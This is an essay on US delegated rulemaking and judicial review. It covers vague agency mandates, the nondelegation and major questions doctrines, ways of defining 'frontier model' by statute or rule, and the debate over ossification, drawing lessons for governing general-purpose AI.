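# Lessons from delegated rulemaking for governing general-purpose AI

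## How agencies turn a statute into rules

In delegated rulemaking, a legislature passes a statute in general terms and leaves a specialist agency to write the detailed rules. American banks, broadcasters and stockbrokers have worked under such rules for most of a century. Lawmakers now have to decide how far to use the same arrangement for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task.

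Detailed statutes are hard to keep current. Suppose a statute covers every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation and lists the tests that a developer must run before release. Developers know exactly what the law requires, but the threshold and the list start to go out of date as soon as the statute passes, and only another statute can change them. Alternatively, the legislature can impose a broad duty, such as controlling "unreasonable" risks, and leave someone else to supply and update the detail. A broad duty goes out of date more slowly, but its practical meaning depends on unelected officials, how fast they work and whose advice they take.

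A legislature delegates when it gives an agency power to make binding decisions under a statute. The Congressional Research Service, in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, puts technical expertise first among the reasons why the US Congress delegates. Congress keeps some control afterwards, since it can amend the agency's powers, repeal a rule or refuse to fund its enforcement. Critics object that the officials who write rules answer less directly to voters, and that their rules may stray from what Congress meant. Congress can meet both objections by writing more precise statutes, but these go out of date more easily.

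For AI in particular, Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, base much of their case for agencies on speed. They argue that an agency can move faster than Congress and can drop or amend its own rules when the technology changes, whereas precedent constrains courts. They weigh these advantages against tight budgets, private salaries that government cannot match, priorities that shift with each administration, and industry lobbying. But their claim about speed is a comparison with Congress, and an agency could easily be faster than Congress and still too slow to keep up with the technology. Some administrative lawyers argue that added procedure and court review have made rulemaking too slow and costly, a problem they call ossification.

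### The regulators and their statutory words

A vague mandate is a statutory duty written in broad terms, such as "unfair" or "public interest", that an agency must make specific. Several of the best-known American regulators work under such mandates.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles competition and consumer protection across most of the economy, with exceptions such as banks and airlines. Section 5 of the FTC Act, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In 1994 Congress narrowed "unfair" for consumer cases by requiring the FTC to show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

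The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses and regulates radio, television, telephone, cable and satellite services. Under *47 USC 303*, it acts as "public convenience, interest, or necessity requires". The U.S. Supreme Court held in *NBC v. United States* (1943) that the "public interest" standard was not too vague for Congress to use when delegating power.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the securities markets, and Congress lets it make many of its rules as "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors".

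Three federal agencies share most bank supervision: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Federal Reserve. All three can act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act.

### Four ways to fill in a vague mandate

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the most formal of the common routes. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets default procedures for agency action. The resulting legislative rule binds everyone within its scope. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that an agency making such a rule "stands in the place of Congress and makes law".

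Guidance is an agency's published interpretation or policy. It has no force of law by itself, but firms have good reason to follow it because it indicates how the agency will enforce a statute. Technical standards can influence firms in a similar way. Sharma and Rozenshtein point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body without rulemaking or enforcement powers, whose voluntary standards many companies adopt.

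An agency can also set general policy through cases against particular firms, a practice that critics call regulation by enforcement. The FTC, for example, issues a complaint, holds a hearing and may order the firm to cease and desist. The order binds only that firm, but the FTC may seek civil penalties from any other firm that engages in the same practice after the order becomes final, if that firm actually knows the practice is unlawful. Congress excluded consent orders from this power. In a consent order, a firm settles by accepting continuing obligations, usually without admitting a violation.

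An agency can also supervise a private body that does the detailed work. The SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Some proposals for AI call for licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether a developer controls its risks adequately.

| Procedure | Legal force | Who takes part | How it changes |
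|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule | Binds everyone within its scope | Anyone who comments; the White House, for significant rules | A new round of notice and comment, with reasons |
| Guidance | None by itself, though a court may find it persuasive | Agency staff and whomever they consult | The agency issues a new document |
| Enforcement case | Binds the firm in the case; a litigated FTC order can expose others to penalties | The agency and the firm; others only with the agency's leave | A new case, or the agency reopens the order because facts, law or the public interest require it |
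| Supervised private body | Binds the body's members or licensees | The body, its industry members and the supervising agency | The body proposes a change and the agency reviews it |

Agencies can use more than one of these procedures to define the same vague phrase, as bank regulators did in 2026. On 27 August, the OCC and the FDIC finalised a joint rule defining "unsafe or unsound practice", effective 2 November. No earlier regulation had defined the phrase. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the definition covers practices that depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that, if continued, would probably cause material harm to a bank's finances or threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule and adopted comparable standards through guidance,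 according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

The difference matters to a bank. The OCC and the FDIC would need another rulemaking to change their definition, while the Federal Reserve can rewrite its guidance without one. The episode also shows that making a broad word specific can make it smaller. Examiners must now give material financial risks priority over nonfinancial ones, as Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* explains. (MRAs, or matters requiring attention, are the formal notices in which examiners direct a bank to fix a problem.)

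### The steps of ordinary rulemaking

Unless a statute prescribes something else, a federal agency makes a legislative rule in this order:

1. The agency identifies the statute that gives it power over the subject and drafts a proposal.
2. If the proposal is "significant", an agency under the presidential review system sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA checks it against the president's policies and collects the views of other agencies. For an economically significant rule, the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs.
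3. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice cites the legal authority and gives either the text of the rule or a description of the issues.
4. Anyone interested may send written comments, typically for at least 30 days.
5. The agency reviews the comments, makes whatever changes it thinks right, and sends a significant final rule back to OIRA.
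6. The agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose and its responses to the comments.
7. The rule takes effect, as a general matter no sooner than 30 days after publication. The agency also submits it to Congress, which can overturn it by a fast-track joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act.

The waiting periods add up to little more than two months. The rest of the time in any rulemaking goes to analysis, answering comments and review inside government. The bank regulators took about ten months from proposal to final rule, even though they only had to write a short definition of an old phrase.

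Agencies may skip notice and comment for guidance and for rules on military and foreign affairs or on government grants and contracts. An agency can also go straight to a final rule for "good cause", when the usual process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies use this exception to issue interim final rules, which take effect at once, and accept comments afterwards. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) also requires each agency to let any interested person petition for a rule to be issued, amended or repealed. Amending or repealing a rule requires the same steps as making one.

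### Who can challenge a rule

A rule that completes these steps may still fail in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, a challenger must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the agency's action caused and that a court could probably remedy. The agency must also have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences, which is why much guidance is not subject to review.

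Standing requirements make it easier to challenge a rule in court for being too strict than for being too weak. A developer that must pay to comply with a rule can nearly always challenge it. Someone who thinks the rule is too weak often lacks standing, because courts do not accept a general interest in good government as an injury, and they may see a risk spread thinly over the whole population as the same kind of interest.

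The default deadline for suing over an agency rule is six years. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years run from the challenger's injury, so a company that did not exist when the Federal Reserve finalised a rule could still sue over it. In an industry full of new companies, an old rule might always be open to challenge. Congress can prevent this by writing into the statute a shorter deadline that runs from the rule's publication.

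A court may set a rule aside if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. On that last ground, judges look for failures of reasoning, such as relying on factors that Congress did not want considered, ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting the agency's own evidence or leaving a significant comment unanswered. They are not supposed to substitute their own policy for the agency's. An agency that changes its policy must explain why, but the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* that it need not prove the new policy better than the old one, which helps agencies keep rules current.

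Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and judges now decide the best reading themselves. Under the ruling, a statute can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by authorising it to define a term or to regulate as "appropriate". An agency's definition of "frontier model" (one of the most capable general-purpose models) should therefore be much easier to defend in court if the AI law authorises the agency to define and redefine the term than if the law is silent.

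Courts can also order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but they rarely review a decision not to bring an enforcement case.

### Two tests for comparing procedures

Whether a rulemaking procedure keeps pace depends on how long it takes to get from a known problem to an enforceable obligation, and how long it then takes to revise that obligation. The first period should start when officials, researchers or journalists have documented the problem, since years can pass before an agency proposes anything. Guidance that firms may lawfully ignore does not end that period. A procedure can produce a rule quickly and still be slow to revise it, because the rule has to go through the whole process again when the technology changes.

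Whether an agency has resisted capture is harder to judge. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Testing for it requires evidence of who shaped the outcome and of whether the outcome departed from the statute's purpose. Firms usually know the most about their own technology, so a large number of industry comments may show only that the agency consulted the people who understood the subject. A departure from the statute's purpose may come from a mistake, a court ruling or a change of president.

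Vague mandates make this test harder to apply, because it is difficult to show that an agency has departed from a purpose as broad as "the public interest". For example, a critic could call the narrower definition in the 2026 bank rule a concession to the banks, while a defender could say it returns supervisors to the statute's purpose of stopping banks from failing. The text of the rule will not settle the argument, so one would have to look at who asked for what, and when.

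### How far the comparison with AI holds

Older regulators offer their strongest lessons on procedure. Unless Congress decided otherwise, a federal AI agency would work under the same APA and face the same courts. Like bank examiners, it would also depend on information that large firms hold. The substantive lessons carry over less well, partly because the FCC and the OCC grant licences and charters that firms need in order to operate. An AI regulator without a licensing power would lack that leverage. AI also spans the jurisdictions of several agencies. Sharma and Rozenshtein give the example of the FCC, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but none over AI in health care or finance.

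The choice of cases needs care as well. The most systematic attempt comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored US federal agencies on five variables that seemed relevant to advanced AI:

- intensiveness, from a count of binding words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's regulations;
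- expertise, from the share of staff with doctorates;
- enforcement against powerful companies, from large fines on members of the S&P 500 index since 2000;
- use of risk assessment, from a count of related terms in the regulations;
- attention to uncertainty, from a similar count of terms such as "scenario analysis".

The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first by a wide margin. The Federal Reserve, the SEC, the OCC and the FDIC all ranked at or above the 98th percentile overall, and the FCC ranked at the 96th. The FTC was not among the agencies at or above the 95th.

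These scores measure regulatory text and staffing more than success. The FCC ranks high largely because it has so many rules. Its regulations contained no uncertainty terms and only four risk-assessment terms, compared with 1,165 for the Federal Reserve, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues found no individual FCC rule that seemed relevant to AI. An agency that makes policy through cases, as the FTC often does, will naturally score low on a count of "shall" and "must". The scores also conflicted with expert judgment. Three of the five experts the researchers interviewed named the Department of Transportation as good at enforcement, but it scored at the 36th percentile.

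A sixth variable, attention to tail risks (unlikely events with very large consequences), would have mattered most for frontier AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues dropped it because their raters agreed on the search terms no better than chance. Two of the five experts thought no federal agency explicitly tries to deal with such risks. If they are right, the older regulators offer few lessons about the hazard that worries many AI lawmakers most.

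A list like this is not a random sample either. The researchers deliberately looked for extreme cases, using a 95th-percentile cut-off that they call arbitrary, and they offer the results as suggestions for study without endorsing any agency's approach. The FTC, the FCC and the financial regulators are also a selected group. All of them have survived, and their records are long partly because firms, courts and Congress have fought over them for decades. Such cases can show how a procedure works and where it tends to fail, but not how likely a new agency with a vague mandate is to do well.

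## How vague a mandate can be

An agency can only fill in details that its statute leaves open, whichever procedure it uses. The FTC and the FCC have regulated for decades under a few broad words, and Congress could give an AI regulator a similarly broad mandate. Whether it should depends on how strong the arguments for broad wording are and how much vagueness the courts will accept.

### The argument for broad wording

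Supporters of broad wording rely on three partly true premises: legislators cannot foresee the technology, agencies can learn as it develops, and rules are easier to amend than statutes.

In the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about subsidies for basic telecommunications, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if Congress had defined the subsidised service as a landline in every home, the programme would long since have become obsolete. Seanhenry VanDyke, whose remarks appear in the Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, warns instead of mission creep. An agency that Congress created with ChatGPT in mind could go on to regulate search results or smart-home devices. Disputes over its limits could also last for decades, as they have over the phrase "waters of the United States" in water pollution law.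 Uncertainty about what future models will do is a good reason to leave a technical threshold open, but a weaker reason to leave open which industry the agency regulates.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that agencies can build deeper expertise than congressional offices, which cover many subjects with few staff. But it also describes an agency definition that failed to keep up. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to change it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls did little. VanDyke suggests that Congress could build some of this expertise itself, through a permanent committee with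 expert staff.

Rules are easier to amend than statutes, but the process can still be slow. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects agency estimates that run from six months to more than four years for a single rule. The Food and Drug Administration put its average at 3.5 years. Broad wording can add to the delay, because each amendment gives opponents another chance to argue that the agency has gone beyond its statute.

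Together, the premises support letting an agency update particular details, but they do not show that Congress should be vague about everything. A statute can be vague about its purpose (what the agency should achieve), its scope (which firms or products it covers) or its means (what the agency may do to them), and each kind of vagueness exposes the agency to a different legal risk.

### Vague purposes

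Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its legislative power to others, so a statute with no discernible purpose may violate the Constitution. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has accepted a delegation if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The justices look for a general policy and boundaries that are clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed the law. They expect more guidance when the agency has greater powers. Congress needs to say very little about how an agency should define a country grain elevator, but it must say more when the agency's decisions will affect the whole national economy.

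The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under this test, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of certain petroleum products without any policy on when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond a general aim of reviving the economy. The Court has upheld instructions to set "just and reasonable" rates and air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", as well as the FCC's "public interest" mandate.

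*Consumers' Research* was a test of whether the Court would become stricter. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications carriers to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC recalculates the contribution rate every quarter, and it reached 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress therefore had to set a numerical cap or rate.

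Six justices disagreed. Kagan read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, since raising twice what the programme needed would be excessive. She also showed that a number can constrain an agency less than words do. A law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would pass the challengers' test while leaving the agency almost unconstrained. Their test would also have threatened the laws that fund the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, none of which contains a number.

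The part of the ruling most useful for technology regulation concerns the statute's description of the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC must revise as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine its programme at will. The majority replied that the FCC could still fund only essential, widely used and affordable services, and only for the groups Congress had named. Congress can therefore let an agency update a definition if it fixes the criteria the agency must apply each time. The majority also let the FCC use a private company to help run the fund, because the company remains subordinate to the agency.

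The ruling has limits as a precedent. Kagan expressly left aside two provisions on "advanced" and "additional" services, which nobody had challenged separately. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. In a 2019 dissent, Gorsuch had proposed that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Under that standard, courts would be more likely than they are now to strike down an instruction to control "unreasonable" AI risks.

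### Vague scope

When a statute is unclear about what it covers, its constitutionality is seldom in doubt, but a court may read it differently from the agency. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine limited that risk by requiring courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and a federal appeals court relied on that decision in January 2025 when it struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules.

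*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute about motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor", a phrase the statute defined only loosely. In 2010 the department counted motors of up to three horsepower as small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today, a court would compare the two readings and adopt the better one, unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the definition to the department.

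Agencies keep much more room where Congress has told them to supply the meaning. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice John Roberts described three kinds of statute that do this. Some expressly let an agency define a term. A nuclear safety law, for example, leaves the regulator to define "substantial safety hazard" in its rules. Some let an agency "fill up the details" of a scheme. Others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court must still decide where the delegated authority ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it, but it does not choose the definition.

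An early test of this approach involved a salary threshold. American labour law exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay, and lets the Secretary of Labor "define and delimit" those terms. The Labor Department has long required a minimum salary for the exemption, and raised that minimum in 2019 from $455 to $684 a week. Robert Mayfield, who ran fast-food restaurants in Texas, objected that the statute described jobs and did not mention pay. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor*, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2024) upheld the threshold. She reasoned that a definition can combine several characteristics, and that salary is a good proxy for the kind of job Congress had in mind.

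Elrod also warned that if a proxy often gives different results from the characteristic Congress chose, the agency is replacing the statute's terms rather than defining them. Most proposed definitions of a frontier model use training computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Suppose a statute covered models with dangerous capabilities and let an agency "define and delimit" the term. A computation threshold would be easy to defend while it picked out the most capable models. As developers learned to get the same capability from less computation, the threshold would miss more of the dangerous models and catch more harmless ones. Under Elrod's reasoning, a developer could then challenge the threshold as unlawful as well as outdated. Her decision binds only the federal courts in three southern states, and other courts may take a different view of proxies.

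### Vague means

An agency with a clear purpose and a clear set of regulated firms can still lose in court because its statute does not clearly allow the action it took. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of great economic or political significance must show "clear congressional authorization", and a court will not read unclear words as granting that power.

The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to base power plant limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency chose a system that included shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Nobody disputed that the agency could limit emissions from individual plants, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized it to base those limits on a shift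 between energy sources. Justice Kagan, dissenting, replied that Congress had used broad words deliberately, so that scientific change would not make the Act obsolete.

No one has settled exactly when a question becomes major. Elrod listed three triggers from a concurring opinion by Gorsuch: having great political significance, regulating a significant part of the economy or requiring billions of dollars in private spending, and intruding into a subject that belongs to state law. She noted that recent cases had involved hundreds of billions of dollars, including $430 billion for the Biden administration's cancellation of student debt. The salary rule's impact was about $472 million in its first year, which she thought far too little to qualify.

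It is therefore uncertain whether AI rules would raise a major question. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, say there is "no doubt" that a licensing system for AI models would, and cite private investment in AI of more than $100 billion in 2024. That figure covers the whole industry, whereas Elrod looked at the effect of the particular rule. By her method, requiring a few developers to report large training runs could fall well below the threshold. A power to block the release of leading models probably would not, and its political significance alone might make it major.

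The Supreme Court's latest case on the major questions doctrine, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), showed how divided the justices are about it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" importation in an emergency, and President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six justices held that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to tax them, but only three of the six (Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett) relied on the doctrine. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

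Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may now matter less than it seemed to. He notes that Justice Barrett described the version she supports as an application of ordinary interpretive methods. Levin is probably right, but the doctrine's decline would help agencies less than one might expect, because Justice Kagan, its leading critic, also refused to find a large new power in the word "regulate". An agency that relies on a general verb in an old statute can lose whether or not a court applies the doctrine.

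Whether the doctrine applies to national security statutes is unsettled. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. Eight months later Roberts wrote that a connection with foreign affairs did not exempt the tariffs from it, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Officials who base AI controls on security laws cannot yet know whether the doctrine will apply to them.

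### Three ways to define a frontier model

Suppose lawmakers want to regulate frontier models and start by defining them with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used that figure in 2023, when no known model had reached it. The definition could appear in a statute, in a rule that a statute expressly authorises, or in an agency's reading of an older law.

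| Source of the definition | How it changes | How a court could strike it down |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in a statute | The legislature passes another statute | On constitutional grounds, such as free speech |
| Rule under express authority | The agency makes a new rule, normally after notice and comment | For missed procedure, poor reasoning, or going beyond the authority granted |
| Inferred from an old statute | The agency or president acts without the legislature | For any defect that would sink an expressly authorised rule, or because the old statute never granted the power |

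A definition fixed in a statute is the hardest to overturn, because nobody can argue that an agency misread its powers, but it can become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two attempts to solve this problem in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. The second test adjusts automatically, but someone must work out the equivalent figure each year, and a developer could challenge an agency that published one without express authority. The final bill dropped that test and covered only models that met the first one and also cost more than $100 million to train. As computation became cheaper, more models would have fallen below the cost threshold, and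 only the legislature could have changed it.

With express authority, an agency can revise the definition. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for the order's reporting duties. If Congress enacted similar words, *Loper Bright* would pose little threat to the definition, and the main question would be how broad the grant was. The final text of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change only the computation thresholds, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission somewhat broader power, since it can also add benchmarks and indicators. A regulator that could change only the thresholds could not switch to capability tests if a breakthrough made computation a poor guide to capability.

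A wide grant carries a different risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law under which the Commerce Department's export control bureau first uses a computation threshold. Ten years later, developers build powerful systems with very little computation, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover them. A sceptical court could decide that Congress had never clearly approved licensing on that basis. *Consumers' Research*, decided in 2025 after the paper was published, suggests a remedy. Congress could name the dangerous capabilities that the agency must always consider and tell it to keep the definition current as technology advances. Because the case concerned nondelegation, this wording would not rule out a major questions challenge, but it would give the agency a much stronger defence.

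An agency that works from an old statute can start at once. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher accept that the Act's power to collect information might support a duty to report large training runs, but they do not think it could support restrictions on releasing a model. No one challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so its legal basis remains untested. The revocation also showed that a president can remove a definition set by executive order without Congress.

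New uses of old statutes also start at a disadvantage in court. Elrod upheld the salary rule partly because the Labor Department had claimed the same power since 1938. In the tariff case, Roberts counted it against the government that no president had used the emergency law to impose tariffs in half a century. An agency that claims authority over frontier models under an old statute will nearly always be doing so for the first time.

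### Proposals for delegating the definition

VanDyke describes a catch-22 for Congress. A statute that lists the known risks may leave an agency powerless against a major new one, because of the major questions doctrine. A statute that covers unknown risks may be too open-ended to survive a nondelegation challenge. Judging by the Supreme Court's record, Congress has more to fear from saying too little about an agency's powers than from granting too much. Since 1935, the Court has not found that a statute lacked an intelligible principle, but it has recently ruled against agencies in several major cases because they lacked clear authority.

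Most scholarly proposals accept some delegation but differ on how to arrange it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* favours a general definition in the statute and a more technical one that an agency issues and updates. The statute provides democratic legitimacy, and the agency's rule can change with the technology. Van Arsdale and Frazier offer pesticide law as a model of express delegation, because its definition of "pest" includes any organism that the administrator declares to be one. Congress can also set a schedule for updates or authorise interim final rules.

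A definition could instead follow an outside technical standard. Agencies must name a fixed version of any standard they adopt, so their rules don't change when the standard does. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that Congress has more freedom, and has long defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, whose later editions apply automatically. For AI, this would require a body whose tests deserved such trust, and there are limits on how far Congress may delegate to private organisations.

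A more unusual idea is to define frontier models by how little anyone understands them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this with chemicals law, under which any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list counts as new. Models would leave the category as regulators became familiar with them, so the definition would adapt as the technology changed. But officials would still need a practical test of familiarity, and might again use computation as a proxy.

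### Whether procedure is the larger obstacle

Even with a perfectly worded mandate, the agency would still have to make its rules through ordinary procedure. Mark and Scher, who work at two AI safety organisations, consider this the largest obstacle to approval regulation, under which a developer would need government permission before training or releasing a model. They expect such a system to survive free speech and due process challenges, but worry that the agency could not revise its criteria fast enough.

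Mark and Scher list the delays an agency faces when it makes a rule. The White House may take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal. Public comment takes 30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and the White House may then take another 90 days to review the final version. With 60 days for comments, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and respond to the public. The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a separate process when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 once the budget office's review is included. They expect the agency to repeat this process each time it updates its safety requirements.

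These figures show how slowly new criteria could arrive, but not every new model would need them. A licensing agency can decide individual applications under a standing rule if the rule is general enough. Agencies also have ways to make rules faster. Mark and Scher think AI rules might qualify for the military and foreign affairs exemption, and they cite a 2012 survey in which agencies had issued a third of federal rules without advance notice. But courts read the "good cause" exception narrowly, so an agency that relied on it for every update would be taking a considerable risk.

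Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions from all three processes into the law that creates the system. They also argue that no existing agency has the power to run such a system, so Congress would have to legislate anyway and could use the same statute to grant that power and remove the delays. But public comments bring in information and make officials explain themselves. Without them, an agency would depend more on what developers chose to tell it about their own models.

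## Notice-and-comment rulemaking and how long it takes

Mark and Scher assume that ordinary rulemaking is slow. Administrative lawyers have argued for more than thirty years about how slow it is and why, and the answer affects how Congress should set up an AI regulator. If added procedure causes most of the delay, Congress can save years by removing it. If the delay comes mainly from difficult subjects, small staffs or political opposition, an exemption from notice and comment would take away the public's chance to comment and save little time.

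### The ossification thesis

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), brought the word "ossification" into the debate over rulemaking at a Duke University symposium in 1990. Two years later Thomas McGarity, a law professor, wrote what became the standard account. According to Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, McGarity and his followers blame the courts most for ossification, and the White House and Congress less.

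In the early 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington began requiring agencies to take a "hard look" at the issues before making a rule. An agency had to explain its decision in detail, justify any departure from past policy and consider alternatives. Most lawyers think the Supreme Court endorsed a version of this doctrine in 1983. Agency staff therefore write each rule with a lawsuit in mind, gathering evidence on every point an opponent might raise. McGarity thought assembling the record and writing the justification might take more time than any other part of the process.

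Presidents added their own checks. Nixon had the White House budget office coordinate the review of environmental and safety rules, Carter required cost-benefit analysis of major rules, and Reagan strengthened the system. Congress required separate analyses of paperwork and of effects on small businesses. Richard Pierce, another leading proponent of the thesis, described the result as a problem of incentives, because an agency that expects a rule to take five to ten years and then have an even chance of surviving in court will seldom start one.

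The thesis therefore predicts that agencies will issue fewer rules, take longer over them, abandon more proposals and turn to guidance or other substitutes. In the classic example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lost six of twelve court cases over its car safety rules but only one over a recall. It gradually stopped setting standards in advance and relied on recalling defective cars. An AI regulator that reacted the same way would act only after a model had caused trouble.

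### What the rule counts show

Until 2012 the evidence was mostly case studies like this one. Yackee and Yackee then studied every notice-and-comment rule they could find from the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990. They chose the department, which manages federal land, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes, because its main agencies had existed throughout the period and its subjects varied widely. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, matched each final rule to its proposal, and compared proposals made up to 1975 with later ones.

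Two of the predictions failed. The department's annual output of proposals and final rules rose by more than half, and it finished about 88% of its proposals in the later period, compared with 89% in the earlier one. The growth in output is weak evidence about the effect of procedure, since Congress can create work for an agency faster than procedure discourages rulemaking. By the late 1980s, most of the Fish and Wildlife Service's rules came from the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, whose budget fell and which Congress largely ignored in the 1980s, issued 36% fewer final rules a year than before.

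As predicted, rulemaking took longer after 1976. Before then, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them. Afterwards it finished about 40% in that time and needed roughly two years to finish 90%. Rules under the Endangered Species Act, which often depend on complicated scientific evidence, took longer than the Fish and Wildlife Service's other rules.

Yackee and Yackee accept that rules slowed down but doubt that they became too slow. McGarity had described one to two years as normal for early FTC rules and five years as troubling. Only 17 of the Interior Department's rules took five years or more. The department may also have used some of the extra time well. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, mainly because the agency now explained its decisions. A 1959 rule for two parks in Utah stated that officials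 had considered "all relevant matters presented". A 1986 rule on signs in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, included nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments.

In an earlier study, Yackee and Yackee used the federal government's twice-yearly list of rules in progress to cover all agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that proposals needing White House review or a small-business analysis did not take significantly longer than other proposals. This is good evidence against blaming those steps for delay, but weaker evidence about the courts. An agency can expect a lawsuit over either kind of rule, and comparing the two cannot detect a delay that affects both.

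William Jordan examined 61 rules that the appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agency recovered at least part of its policy in all but five cases. *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (Coglianese 2002) reports that courts reverse few rules. But Pierce's argument was about the fear of losing, and a rule that an agency never proposes because it expects to lose does not appear in the court records or in the Interior Department's count.

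The evidence on whether agencies substitute other procedures for notice and comment is mixed. Connor Raso compared guidance with legislative rules at five agencies, including the EPA and the FCC, from 1996 to 2006, and found on average only eight significant guidance documents for every hundred legislative rules. In *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, O'Connell (2007) found that many agencies still used notice and comment heavily between 1983 and 2003, but that a wide range of them were issuing more binding rules without prior comment. Agencies that increasingly avoid a procedure probably find it burdensome, even if they still use it often.

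### The rules that matter most

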